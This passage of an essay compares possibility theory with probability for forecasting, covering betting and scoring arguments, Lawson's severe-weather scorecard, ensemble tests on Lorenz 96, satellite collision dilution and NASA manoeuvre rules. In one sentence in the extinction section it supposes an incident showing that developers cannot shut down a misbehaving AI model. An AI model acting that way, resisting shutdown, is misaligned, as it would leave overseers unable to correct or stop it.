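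The same paper interprets degrees of possibility differently for personal beliefs. It starts from ordinary bets, in which a person names one price and will take either side. Dubois and colleagues accept the price but doubt that it reveals the belief behind it. Even odds may reflect knowledge, as with the fair coin, or ignorance, as with the unknown match. The researchers therefore recommend that an observer who knows only the odds assume the least committed state of belief that would produce them. They prove that this state is always a possibility distribution, and that only one distribution fits any given odds.

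For the ferry, the least committed state puts a weight of 0.3 on sailing and leaves 0.7 undecided between sailing and cancellation. If forced to bet, the traveller splits the undecided 0.7 equally, so a possibility of 0.7 for cancellation becomes a betting probability of 35%. The expected loss is €35, and the refundable booking is worth buying. But the equal split depends on how the traveller lists the outcomes. If the list separates cancellation for weather from cancellation for engine trouble, two thirds of the undecided weight goes to cancellation, and its betting probability rises to 47% without any new evidence.

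Spohn's whole-number ranks of disbelief suggest a much lower probability. Dubois and Prade explain that a rank of k can be read as a probability of about εᵏ, for some small number ε. With ε = 0.1, a rank of 7 means about one in ten million. This reading also supports the maximum rule. Adding a probability of about 10⁻⁵ to one of about 10⁻³ still gives about 10⁻³, so the probability that at least one of two events happens is about that of the more probable one. This works only for a few events at a time, because the probabilities of ten events at 10⁻³ can add up to 10⁻².

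Turning ranks into degrees from 0 to 1 requires a convention. If each step of disbelief multiplies the degree by 0.7, then a degree of 0.7 is one step below full possibility, and cancellation has a probability of roughly 0.1. The expected loss is around €10, and the refundable booking is a waste of money.

On an ordinal scale, finally, 0.7 only places cancellation below sailing, and there is no expected loss to calculate.

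| Reading of "possibility 0.7" | Probability of cancellation | Refundable booking for €30 | Cancellations to expect in 100 similar crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper probability | Between 0 and 0.7 | Undecided | 70 or fewer |
| Least committed belief behind betting odds | 0.35, for betting purposes | Worth buying | About 35, if the odds are right |
| Order of magnitude | Roughly 0.1 | Not worth buying | Around 10 |
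| Bare ranking | None stated | No calculation | No number |

If 60 of the 100 crossings were cancelled, the traveller would have been right under the upper-probability reading and badly wrong under the betting and order-of-magnitude readings. So nobody can check a forecaster's published degree of possibility unless the forecaster says which reading is meant.

### The argument that only probabilities will do

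The best-known objection to this is the sure-loss argument for the laws of probability. In de Finetti's version, a bookmaker posts one price for each ticket and must buy or sell at that price, whichever the customer chooses. Suppose the traveller posts the two degrees of possibility as prices, €0.70 for a ticket on cancellation and €1 for a ticket on sailing. A customer sells the traveller both tickets for €1.70. Exactly one of them will pay €1, so the traveller loses €0.70 whether or not the ferry sails.

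De Finetti came to prefer an argument based on scoring forecasts to one based on betting, because a bookmaker may have reasons to misstate a price. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, give the example of a bookmaker who thinks an event has a 50% chance but expects the customer to think 75%. The bookmaker does best to post something like 70% and sell overpriced tickets. The Brier score removes this incentive because the forecaster has no customer to exploit.

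The scoring argument reaches the same result. *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, gives the example of someone who forecasts 0.6 for an event and 0.7 for its opposite. Under the Brier score, the total penalty is 0.4² + 0.7² = 0.65 if the event happens and 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.45 if it doesn't. Lowering both forecasts by 0.15, to 0.45 and 0.55, makes them add up to 1 and reduces the penalty to 0.605 if the event happens and 0.405 if it doesn't, so the revised forecasts do better in either case. The paper also sets out conditions under which the two arguments still agree when another score replaces the Brier score.

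The statistician Dennis Lindley argued for "the inevitability of probability" in a 1982 paper. Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, restates the core of Lindley's approach for an event and its opposite. If the two forecasts don't add up to 1, and only then, some small change to them lowers the penalty whether or not the event happens.

The traveller's possibilities fail this test too. As forecasts, 0.7 and 1 receive a penalty of 1.09 if the ferry is cancelled and 0.49 if it sails. Forecasts of 0.35 and 0.65 do better in both cases, with penalties of 0.845 and 0.245. The betting reading also gave 0.35 and 0.65, and the two methods always agree when there are only two outcomes. Anyone who must give a single number for each outcome and wants a low Brier score should first convert possibilities into probabilities.

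### Why one-sided bets are safe

De Finetti's arguments assume that a person must name a single price for a bet and be willing to either buy or sell at that price. Seidenfeld and colleagues recount that the statistician C. A. B. Smith dropped this requirement and let the bookmaker post a lower price for buying and a higher one for selling.

Suppose the traveller uses necessities as buying prices and possibilities as selling prices. The traveller then pays nothing for a ticket on cancellation and up to €0.30 for a ticket on sailing, and sells the cancellation ticket for at least €0.70 and the sailing ticket for at least €1. A customer who sells the traveller both tickets receives at most €0.30 and has to pay out €1, while a customer who buys both pays at least €1.70 and collects €1. No combination of trades guarantees the traveller a loss.

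One-sided prices avoid a sure loss if at least one probability distribution lies within all of them. *Possibilistic inferential models* notes that possibility measures meet this condition if some outcome has degree 1 (or, with infinitely many outcomes, if the degrees come arbitrarily close to 1). If a distribution puts all its probability on an outcome with degree 1, every event that includes this outcome has a possibility of 1 and every other event has a probability of 0, so no event's probability exceeds the ceiling set by its possibility.

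Prices can also avoid a sure loss and still set looser limits than necessary. Seidenfeld and colleagues describe a forecaster who gives each of three outcomes a probability between 0.10 and 0.35. Equal probabilities of one third fit these limits, so no combination of bets can guarantee the forecaster a loss. But if two of the outcomes have at most 0.35 each, the third must have at least 0.30, so the stated minimum of 0.10 is needlessly low. Normalised possibility measures avoid this problem because Π and N are exactly the highest and lowest values allowed by the probabilities that fit them.

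So de Finetti's argument does not show that possibility theory is irrational. But a person can stay safe by refusing almost every bet. In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues describe a bookmaker facing an expert who already knows the outcome. Any selling price below €1 and any buying price above zero give the expert a chance to profit, so the safe strategy is to buy at zero and sell at €1. These prices correspond to the vacuous statement Π = 1, N = 0, whatever the bookmaker believes. Seidenfeld and colleagues add that even against an ordinary customer, a bookmaker can post a wider gap between the two prices than the evidence warrants, in the hope of better terms. One-sided bets can therefore show that a pair of numbers is coherent, but they are a poor way to find out whether it reflects what the person believes.

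### Scoring a pair of numbers

A natural test is to compare the pair with the outcomes of many forecasts. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines a set of interval forecasts as calibrated if the number of events that occur lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. If the traveller gives each of 100 crossings a necessity of cancellation of 0 and a possibility of 0.7, the forecasts pass as long as no more than 70 crossings are cancelled. The paper notes that a forecaster who always answers "0 to 1" passes every time. The test can therefore detect possibilities that are too low, but it gives forecasters no reason to lower those that are too high.

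For single probabilities, scores such as the Brier score solve this problem because they are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting honestly. Seidenfeld and colleagues looked for an equivalent for intervals. They started with a penalty based on whichever end of the interval favors the forecaster, which is the squared distance from the upper end to 1 if the event happens and from the lower end to 0 if it doesn't. Under this rule, the interval from 0 to 1 gets a perfect score whether or not the event happens.

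The obvious repair, adding the interval's width to the penalty, can reward forecasters for claiming more precision than their evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports only "between 0.25 and 0.75". Whether or not the event happens, reporting that interval gets a penalty of 1/16 + 1/2 = 9/16, while reporting exactly 0.5 gets a penalty of 1/4.

No change to the width penalty solves this problem. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 0.5 receives a penalty of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Suppose the interval from 0.25 to 0.75 also receives the same penalty either way. If that penalty is below 0.25, a person who believes 50% would score better by announcing the interval. If it is 0.25 or more, a person who believes the interval loses nothing by announcing 50%. Unequal penalties create the same problem, because the penalties for single probabilities form a continuous curve, and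 any pair of penalties for an interval must lie on that curve or to one side of it. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove more generally (journal version 2012) that no continuous score consisting of a single number is strictly proper for interval forecasts.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, draw a starker conclusion from the requirement that an honest report do at least as well as any other under every probability the forecaster considers open. A forecaster who knows nothing regards every probability from 0 to 1 as open. For honesty to be this forecaster's best policy, "0 to 1" must get the lowest penalty whether or not the event happens. But then the traveller, whose honest interval is 0 to 0.7, could also announce "0 to 1" without risking a worse score. Honesty is just as good for the traveller only if both reports always get the same score. By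 this argument, every forecast that leaves both outcomes open must get the same score, so the score can't show which of them is better. The example uses only intervals that come from possibility distributions, so the result applies to possibility theory too.

Several researchers have found ways around these results, each by changing what the forecaster has to do.

Seidenfeld and colleagues use two scores, the second only to break ties on the first. The first gives a penalty of (1 − x)² if the event happens and 1 + x² if it doesn't, where x is the announced lower end of the probability range. A forecaster who judges each report by its worst expected penalty will announce the true lower end. The second score does the same for the upper end. The method works for forecasters who decide by the worst case, or who use the worst case to choose among forecasts that are each best under some probability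 they haven't ruled out.

In Singh and colleagues' scheme, the person using the forecast promises the forecaster a share of the gains from acting on it. Before acting, the user must decide how to weigh the probabilities the forecast leaves open. If the forecaster knows the weights in advance, an interval and a suitably chosen single probability can earn the same reward. The user therefore draws the weights at random after receiving the forecast and discloses only the odds of each draw. If a forecaster believes "50% to 70%", the user may act on 50%, 70% or anything between, and the forecaster does best on average by reporting both ends correctly.

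Schervish and colleagues study elicitation without scoring intervals. They offer a person single-number forecasts under an ordinary proper score and ask which ones are acceptable. If "acceptable" means that at least one open probability makes the forecast the best choice, the answers reproduce the set of open probabilities exactly. If the person instead decides by the worst case, their answers under the Brier score give only a single number, which is 50% if the interval contains it and otherwise the end nearest to 50%. An examiner therefore has to know how people make decisions to interpret their forecasts.

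Konek thinks the impossibility results matter less in practice. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Delphi group in the United States collected interval forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths from many modelling teams. It scored each interval by its width, plus a penalty if the outcome fell outside it. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval. If 230 people were admitted, a forecast of 100 to 200 admissions would score 100 + 20 × 30 = 700, while a forecast of 100 to 250 would score only 150. By November 2021 the group was using these scores to select the ten best models of the previous 12 weeks and weight them in a joint forecast. Konek adds that an incentive to narrow an interval may do good if it leads an overcautious expert to share useful information.

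Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler draw the opposite lesson in *Scoring imprecise credences*. The philosopher Jim Joyce had held that beliefs are rational because they are close to the truth, and also that a set of probabilities represents beliefs better than a single probability does. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a version of the impossibility theorem to argue that nobody can keep both positions.

The pandemic example supports Konek for quantities that people can count every week. It doesn't transfer to a yes-or-no event, whose outcome is either 1 or 0. An interval from 0.1 to 0.7 contains neither value, even if it is an excellent summary of the evidence.

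### Lawson's scorecard

Lawson (2026), in *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps*, scores a forecast with five numbers instead of one. The examples come from severe weather, for which the US Storm Prediction Center grades the risk as none, marginal, slight, enhanced, moderate or high. In one scenario, the signals conflict, the forecast gives these grades possibilities of 0.10, 0.10, 0.40, 0.55, 0.30 and 0, and the outcome is "enhanced".

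No grade reaches 1, so the distribution is subnormal. Lawson divides every degree by the highest, 0.55, before calculating four of the five numbers.

| Number | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of truth | Rescaled degree of the outcome that occurred | 1 |
| Diffuseness | Average of all the rescaled degrees | 0.44 |
| Support margin | Depth of truth minus diffuseness | 0.56 |
| Ignorance | 1 minus the highest original degree | 0.45 |
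| Conditional necessity of the truth | 1 minus the highest rescaled degree of any other outcome | 0.27 |

The forecast gave the correct grade the most support, but it spread its support fairly widely, and "slight" was a close second. In another scenario, the forecast gives "none" a possibility of 0.85 and "moderate" a possibility of 0, and a moderate outbreak follows. The scorecard clearly distinguishes this confident failure from the earlier hesitant success, with a depth of truth of 0, a support margin of −0.20 and ignorance of only 0.15.

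Lawson leaves open whether the five numbers are proper in any sense, that is, whether they reward honest forecasts, but argues that they discourage gaming because improving one usually worsens another. This doesn't hold for the ignorance number. The other four numbers use the rescaled degrees, so a forecaster can declare any level of ignorance without affecting them.

A companion method in the same paper gives forecasters an incentive to hide their ignorance. To apply the logarithmic score, Lawson converts the degrees into probabilities and assigns the 0.45 to an extra outcome called "unsure", which never counts as having occurred. "Enhanced" then gets a probability of 0.21. If the forecaster had hidden the ignorance by multiplying all the degrees by the same factor so that the highest was 1, "enhanced" would have got 0.38. Every other grade above zero would have risen in the same proportion,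 so the forecaster would have scored better whichever of these grades occurred.

Lawson proposes to test ignorance over many forecasts by checking whether those with high ignorance tend to have lower support margins. The paper's data can't settle this, because Lawson simulated them and made ignorance follow difficulty. Lawson drew the weather for 800 days from approximate historical frequencies, and only about six of those days were high-risk. Lawson made the forecast's top grade correct 82% of the time on quiet days but only 18% of the time on high-risk days, and set average ignorance at 0.06 for quiet days and 0.52 for high-risk ones.

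The simulation also tests whether forecasts with a higher conditional necessity are right more often, as they should be if necessity means anything. Lawson kept only the forecasts whose top grade had a necessity above a threshold, raised the threshold step by step, and plotted the share that were correct. That share stays nearly flat at around 83%, then rises modestly above a threshold of 0.8. Lawson attributes the flatness to the system's high accuracy and expects a clearer pattern from real data. That may be right, but accuracy could still have risen by 17 points, and it barely changed over most of the range of necessity.

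### When no outcome is fully possible

Subnormal distributions cause problems even before anyone scores them. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a possibility of 0.3 and its absence a possibility of 0.5. The necessity of the event is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is higher than its possibility. Under the upper-probability reading, the probability would have to be at least 0.5 and at most 0.3, which is impossible. If the figures are read as one-sided prices, the forecaster is committed to selling a ticket that pays €1 if the event happens for €0.30 and buying it back for €0.50, so a customer gains €0.20 each time they buy a ticket and sell it back.

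Lawson treats the shortfall from 1, here 0.5, as ignorance. In Smets's model, which Dubois and colleagues use, the same 0.5 measures conflict between the pieces of evidence. The two interpretations lead to different numbers:

| | Lawson | Smets's model |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the missing 0.5 | Ignorance | Conflicting evidence |
| Support for the event | 0 | 0 |
| Support for its absence | 0.4 | 0.2 |
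| Probability of the event | 0.19 | 0.3 |
| Probability of its absence | 0.31 | 0.7 |
| Left over as "unsure" | 0.5 | 0 |

Lawson rescales the degrees to 0.6 and 1, then calculates the support figures as necessities. Smets's model calculates support by subtracting from the highest degree, 0.5, instead of from 1, so the support for absence is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Both methods prevent necessity from exceeding possibility, but only by changing what necessity means.

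Lawson has a good reason for wanting subnormal distributions. A normalised distribution can't distinguish a fair coin from a match between two unknown teams. Heads and tails each have a probability of 0.5, but normalisation requires at least one of them to have a possibility of 1. Since nothing distinguishes the sides, both get 1. The two teams also get 1 each, because nothing is known against either, so the necessities are the same too. An upper and lower probability of 0.5 would describe the coin correctly, but no normalised possibility distribution produces that pair.

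Lawson's remedy is to give the match lower degrees than the coin. This reverses the usual convention, in which a lack of evidence raises every degree to 1. A reader who sees 0.3 and 0.5 also cannot tell whether the evidence was thin or contradictory, since Lawson lists conflicting evidence as one source of ignorance. If a forecaster worries that the list of outcomes may be incomplete, Shackle's residual hypothesis covers this. Adding "something else" with a possibility of 1 normalises the distribution and shows the reader where the gap is. Conflict is better stated as a separate number, because a customer can exploit contradictory prices but not a note that two sources disagree.

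### An event that leaves nobody to score it

The betting and scoring methods fail for human extinction for a more basic reason. If a ticket pays out only on extinction, nobody will be left to pay or collect. A seller should therefore accept any price, however probable extinction seems, so the selling price no longer gives an upper limit on the probability.

Scores fail in the same way. The expected Brier penalty for announcing p while believing q is normally q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², but nobody can impose the first term after extinction. The remaining term, (1 − q)p², is smallest when p is 0, whether the forecaster privately believes 3% or 90%. The problem affects both single probabilities and pairs of numbers. Lawson's framework doesn't address it, because it assumes that one of the listed outcomes occurs and that someone observes it. The paper's list of open questions includes "How do you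 evaluate ignorance?"

If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, survivors could still score the forecasts, but a single outcome tests a possibility and necessity pair as poorly as it tests a single probability. The catastrophe would refute only a possibility of 0, and a century without one would refute only a necessity of 1.

Many of a forecaster's errors can be found before the outcome is known. Anyone can check that some outcome has degree 1 and that the necessities follow from the possibilities. Under minimal specificity, a possibility below 1 also requires knowledge that counts against the event, and the forecaster can publish that knowledge. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a possibility of 0.4 only because developers can shut down any model that misbehaves. If an incident shows that they can't, the possibility has to return to 1. A forecaster who leaves it at 0.4 must give another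 reason or admit that the number never depended on the first. This tests the link between the evidence and the forecast, but not whether 0.4 was the right degree originally.

The degree itself can be checked only against the forecaster's record on other questions. If it is read as an upper probability, at most about 20 of 200 events with a possibility of 0.1 should occur. Forty occurrences would show that the forecaster sets ceilings too low, which is the more dangerous error when forecasting a catastrophe. If only three occurred, that would not be evidence of a mistake, even if a ceiling of 0.02 would have been more useful.

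## The argument that possibility suits events of low predictability

Lawson (2024), in *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability*, argues that possibility is most useful for events of low predictability, meaning those that are hard to forecast however skilful the forecaster is. Continental weather becomes unpredictable beyond about 10 to 14 days, and an event can also be unpredictable because the atmosphere is close to tipping between two outcomes. Despite the title, Lawson recommends using possibility alongside probability, not instead of it.

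The argument has four premises:

1. A single probability can't distinguish balanced evidence from no evidence.
2. Rare or unprecedented events provide no usable frequencies.
3. Forecasters can tell whether an event is possible earlier, and more reliably, than they can tell how probable it is.
4. People whom the event would hurt badly gain most from an upper limit on its probability.

### Balanced evidence and missing frequencies

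If half of a set of computer simulations predict a storm, a forecaster may give the storm a 50% probability. A forecaster may also default to 50% for an unprecedented event that nobody knows anything about. The number is the same although the evidence is very different, as with the fair coin and the unknown match, so the first premise is true.

Possibility theory doesn't solve this problem, though. Because nothing rules out either event, both get Π = 1 and N = 0. Lawson can distinguish them only by giving up normalisation and assigning the gap between the highest possibility degree and 1 to an "unsure" category.

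The two measures are more useful when the observations all agree. Suppose a certain kind of flood has not occurred on any of 20 comparable days. If its true probability were 14% a day, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no floods in 20 days, so 14% is a reasonable ceiling. After 1,000 days without a flood, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 0.3%. The observed frequency is 0% in both cases, but the ceiling also reflects how much evidence there is.

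The second premise is true of frequencies, but people can also derive probabilities from theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts. A shortage of observations is a problem for possibility theory too, since degrees of possibility also need a source. Lawson takes them from rules written by experts.

### How 9.3 cm of snow becomes a possibility of 0.38

The Uinta Basin in Utah can have high ozone pollution in winter. After heavy snow, calm weather traps cold air in the basin together with emissions from oil and gas production. The snow keeps the air cold and reflects sunlight back through it, which helps ozone to form. Lawson illustrates the method with a simplified version of Clyfar, a forecasting system for the basin. It has two rules:

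- If the wind is calm and the snow is deep, ozone is elevated.
- If the wind is breezy, ozone stays at its background level.

In the example, the wind blows at 1.6 metres per second, which counts as "calm" to degree 0.77. The snow is 9.3 cm deep, which counts as "deep" to degree 0.38. "And" takes the smaller value, so the first rule applies to degree 0.38, and Lawson concludes that elevated ozone is "somewhat possible". The system applies the second rule in the same way, then keeps the highest degree that any rule gives for each ozone level.

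There is no uncertainty about the snow in this example, so the 0.38 is a degree of truth. The system turns it into a degree of possibility by assuming that elevated ozone becomes less possible at exactly the same rate as the snow becomes less deep. That may be a good approximation, but only observations from past winters can confirm it.

Lawson also describes possibility as an upper bound on probability. A possibility of 0.38 is an upper bound only if ozone is elevated on at most 38% of days with this reading, which the rules don't ensure. The figure measures how strongly the rules support elevated ozone, but an upper bound has to reflect how much evidence there is against it.

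The difference matters most for outcomes that no rule covers. To keep the example simple, Lawson includes a category for extreme ozone but no rule for it, so its degree is 0. If that degree is a possibility, extreme ozone is impossible. Minimal specificity would give it 1, because nothing in the system counts against it. The "unsure" category helps only when no rule applies fully. On a day that is breezy to degree 1, "unsure" gets 0 and extreme ozone still looks impossible. Such a system therefore can't distinguish an outcome its designers overlooked from one they had good reason to exclude, which is a serious weakness in a method meant for unprecedented events.

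The 2024 paper leaves open how to score such forecasts, a gap that Lawson's later scorecard tries to fill.

### Is "possible" easier, or just vaguer?

A forecast stops being useful when, on average, it is no more informative than the event's long-run frequency. Lawson suggests that possibility forecasts stay useful further ahead, because judging whether an event is possible is easier than judging how probable it is. They could also save computation, because halving the distance between a weather model's grid points takes about eight times as much computation, and a forecaster with a less specific question may not need the finer grid. The paper doesn't measure how much further ahead possibility forecasts remain useful.

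A weaker question may be easier to answer only because its answer is less informative. Anyone can safely say a year ahead that a severe frost is possible on 12 February, but a farmer can't use that information. Possibility forecasts should therefore be judged by how early a forecaster can justify a possibility below 1 or a necessity above 0.

Even a possibility below 1 may add nothing. If the farmer's records show severe frost on 5% of February days, a forecast that gives frost a possibility of 0.4 is less informative, because it allows any probability up to 40%. The third premise is more promising for events with no reliable long-run frequency, but for such events it is also hardest to check whether a possibility of 0.4 was justified.

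### Tests on a toy atmosphere

Noémie Le Carrer and two co-authors have tested possibility theory on ensemble forecasts. An ensemble is a set of runs of one weather model from slightly different starting conditions, and forecasters often use the share of runs that produce a storm as a guide to its probability. In *A possibilistic interpretation of ensemble forecasts*, Le Carrer and Green (2020) object that forecasters tend to choose the starting conditions whose effects grow fastest, rather than a random sample. Extreme events also arise from small-scale interactions that few runs reproduce, so one storm in 12 runs doesn't imply a probability of about 8%.

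Both methods in the study draw a bell-shaped curve around each run's prediction. The standard method, called Gaussian dressing, averages the curves to get a probability distribution. The possibility method takes the highest curve at each point. Suppose eleven runs predict mild weather and one predicts severe frost. With narrow curves, averaging gives frost a probability of about 8%, while taking the maximum gives both frost and mild weather a possibility of 1, because the lone run counts as much as the other eleven together.

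Le Carrer and Green compared the methods on Lorenz 96, a set of equations that researchers often use as a toy atmosphere. The full equations supplied the "true" weather. The forecasts came from a version that replaces the small-scale processes with a formula, much as real weather models simplify the atmosphere. For each forecast range, from one to seven days, Le Carrer and Green fitted both methods to 4,000 ensembles with known outcomes and tested them on 10,000 others. The extreme event was a value in the lowest 5% of the long-run record, and the common event was a value just above the middle.

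To use ordinary scores, the researchers converted each pair of necessity and possibility into a probability between the two. Wherever they placed it, the possibility method did as well as or slightly better than Gaussian dressing on the logarithmic score. But at any rate of false alarms, the two methods detected the same share of events. The possibility method often gave an event no chance, which kept it from reaching the highest detection rates until the researchers put more weight on cases where the event occurred. In this test, at least, the possibility method did not reveal signs of an extreme event that the probability method had missed.

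Le Carrer's later study, *On the guarantees derived from a possibilistic interpretation of ensemble predictions*, replaces the fitted curves with an archive of past forecasts and outcomes. The method divides the range of values into 30 bins. For each bin containing at least one of the ensemble's 24 runs, it looks up what happened when earlier runs fell into that bin and builds a possibility distribution, with higher degrees when there are few past cases. It then takes the maximum of these distributions across the bins.

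A 90% interval then contains every value with a possibility of at least 0.1. Le Carrer calls an interval guaranteed if it contains the outcome at least as often as its stated level. The test used 40,000 simulated weeks:

| Source of the intervals | Common event: guaranteed for | Extreme event: guaranteed for |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed ensemble | 1 day ahead | 1 day ahead |
| Gaussian dressing | All ranges up to 7 days | Up to 3 days ahead |
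| Possibility, with a 3-year or 30-year archive | All ranges up to 7 days | All ranges up to 7 days |
| Possibility, with a far larger archive | All ranges up to 7 days | Not at high levels and longer ranges |

The extra protection makes the intervals wider. With a three-year archive, they are too wide to be practical at long range. A 30-year archive makes them usable, though they are still wider than those from Gaussian dressing.

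The result is weaker than it looks, because the test for the extreme event covers only the roughly 2,000 cases that ended in an extreme event. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can fail this test. For example, a forecaster with no current information could always give the central 90% of the long-run record as the interval. That interval would contain the outcome 90% of the time, but it would miss every outcome in the lowest 5%.

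This also helps explain why the possibility intervals got worse as the archive grew. More data brought the distribution closer to the true probabilities, which give very little weight to rare outcomes. Le Carrer treats this as a limitation of possibility theory, which works best when information is incomplete. The study compares intervals with the same stated level, not the same width, so a probability forecaster might have done as well by issuing wider intervals.

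*Beyond probabilities* (Le Carrer and Ferson, 2021) extends the method by combining the ensemble with other imperfect sources, such as what followed similar states in the past. On Lorenz 96, it reports equal or better skill without extra calibration, with the clearest advantage at long range. The thesis *A possibilistic framework for interpreting ensemble predictions in weather forecasting* (Le Carrer, 2021) extends the method to the realistic problem of how heavily to load a ship when the sea level in port a week later is uncertain. The possible sea levels limit how deep the ship may sit in the water. The thesis reports both potential and limitations.

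### Cautious users and low thresholds

Le Carrer (2021), in *Possibly extreme, probably not*, presents the guaranteed intervals as promising for risk-averse decisions, which is the fourth premise. But cautious people can also protect themselves with ordinary probabilities. Suppose closing a port costs €10,000 and a storm surge in an open port costs €1 million. Closing is worthwhile on average if the probability of a surge exceeds 1%, but a cautious manager can close at 0.5%. The equal detection rates that Le Carrer and Green found suggest that lowering the threshold would have worked as well on Lorenz 96.

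However, a lower threshold can't replace a ceiling when some forecasts have much better evidence than others. Suppose two ports each receive a forecast of 0.5%. One has long records, which put its ceiling at 0.6%, while the other is new and has a ceiling of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.4% would close both ports, whereas a rule that closes any port with a ceiling above 1% would close only the new one, whose forecast is based on little evidence.

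An ordinary interval, "0 to 20%", gives the manager the same information as the ceiling from possibility theory, and so does a probability distribution over the unknown frequency of surges. Intervals can also express more, because in a valid possibility pair either Π is 1 or N is 0. Lawson notes that one bit and one decimal are therefore enough to write the pair down. If the evidence supports a probability between 20% and 40%, the tightest pair that covers this range is Π = 0.4 and N = 0, which loses the lower limit.

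Other researchers use several probabilities at once. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, in *Environmental Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, apply a "confidence approach" to insurance pricing when hurricane models disagree, in which higher stakes call for a wider range of probabilities. The fourth premise is therefore a good reason to report some kind of ceiling, but not necessarily a possibility.

### Satellites and false confidence

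Research on satellite collisions provides a separate, more direct argument for consonant measures such as possibility and necessity. Operators estimate how far apart two objects will pass and calculate the probability of a collision. They typically move a satellite if this probability is at least 1 in 10,000.

Suppose two satellites will collide if they pass within 10 metres of each other, and the best estimate is that they will pass 500 metres apart. Let σ be the typical error of the estimate, R the collision distance and d the estimated miss distance. If errors follow a bell curve and are equally large in both directions, then approximately:

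Probability of collision = (R² / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Possibility of collision = exp(−(d − R)² / 2σ²)

The possibility is the probability of an error at least as large as the smallest one that would turn the estimated miss into a collision.

| Typical error | Probability of collision | Possibility of collision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.00000002 | 0.000006 |
| 350 m | 0.00015 | 0.38 |
| 5 km | 0.000002 | 0.995 |

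With an error of 350 metres, the probability is above the threshold and the operator moves the satellite. With an error of 5 kilometres, the operator knows much less about where the satellites are, yet the probability drops to 2 in a million and the operator doesn't move the satellite. The probability drops because the belief is spread over a larger area, and the collision zone is a tiny part of it. Specialists call this probability dilution. Once the error exceeds about 710 metres, even an estimate of a direct hit gives a probability below 1 in 10,000, so an operator who follows the rule will never move the satellite, even if a collision is coming.

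In 2019, Michael Balch, Ryan Martin and Scott Ferson connected this to a general result called the false confidence theorem. When statisticians express their conclusion about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution, there is always some false statement that is very likely to receive a high degree of belief. For example, a spread-out distribution puts nearly all its probability outside a tiny circle around the true value, so it strongly supports the false statement that the true value lies outside the circle.

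The possibility in the table avoids this problem. If the satellites are going to collide, the possibility of collision will fall below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, so the false statement "they will miss" will get a necessity above 0.95 at most 5% of the time. This works because a set of outcomes is always at least as possible as each of its members. The maximum rule seemed doubtful when it made ten far-fetched ways of losing a parcel no more possible than one, but here it keeps the possibility of collision from shrinking just because the set of collision outcomes is small. *Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion* (2026) continues this work by merging several distributions that each have the same guarantee.

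*The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the theorem reveals no paradox. Collisions are rare for any given pair of satellites, so someone who knows nothing about a pair should give a collision a low probability, and predicting a rare event takes evidence. This is a good answer to the charge that the low probability is irrational, but it doesn't help an operator who needs to know whether the probability is low because of good tracking data or because there is no data.

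There are also remedies besides possibility. *Space Oddity?* also reports that the usual collision probability can be badly biased, but shows that standard statistical methods can give highly accurate conclusions about the miss distance. *Overcoming Dilution of Collision Probability in Satellite Conjunction Analysis via Confidence Distribution* uses a confidence distribution, which spreads confidence over the possible values of an unknown quantity.

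### Eight times as many manoeuvres

An upper bound also leads to more false alarms, and NASA has estimated how many more manoeuvres it would require. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, examined about 11,000 close approaches involving twelve NASA spacecraft in 2017 and 2018. They compared three rules:

- The usual rule moves the satellite if the probability of collision is above 1 in 10,000.
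- A "maximum probability" rule asks how high the probability could rise if better tracking reduced the error, and applies the same threshold to that figure.
- An "ellipse overlap" rule moves the satellite unless the region that contains its relative position with 95% confidence is clear of the collision zone. In the example above, this means moving unless the possibility of collision is below about 0.05.

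| Time before closest approach | Usual rule | Maximum probability | Ellipse overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 33 | 75 | 335 |
| 2 days | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 3 days | 59 | 111 | 378 |

Operators usually have to decide about two days ahead, when the overlap rule requires nearly eight times as many manoeuvres as the usual rule. Changing the confidence level to 90% or 99% makes little difference. The maximum-probability rule roughly doubles the number. This rule is a ceiling that uses only ordinary probabilities, and it assumes that better tracking would leave the estimated miss distance unchanged, which is rarely true.

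Hejduk and colleagues accept that a low probability based on poor tracking is no evidence of safety, but they disagree with Balch about the burden of proof. In C4ISRNET's *We don't really know what we don't know in orbit* (2020), Balch gives his standard for every close approach: "Prove to me this conjunction will not result in a collision." The NASA team instead requires evidence to justify a manoeuvre, since thrusters can stick and manoeuvres interrupt scientific work. It adds that about 95% of potential collisions involve debris too small to track, a risk every operator accepts by launching. Hejduk and Snow (2018), in *CA Risk Assessment Approaches*, label the overlap method "possibilistic" and say it addresses an "entirely different question", whether the data support the possibility of a collision.

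The false confidence theorem supports Balch on one point by showing that a low probability may reflect ignorance. But an operator can't use it to decide how many unnecessary manoeuvres are worth making to prevent one collision. Narayanan and Kapoor take a position like NASA's when they place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI.

### Climate in 2100

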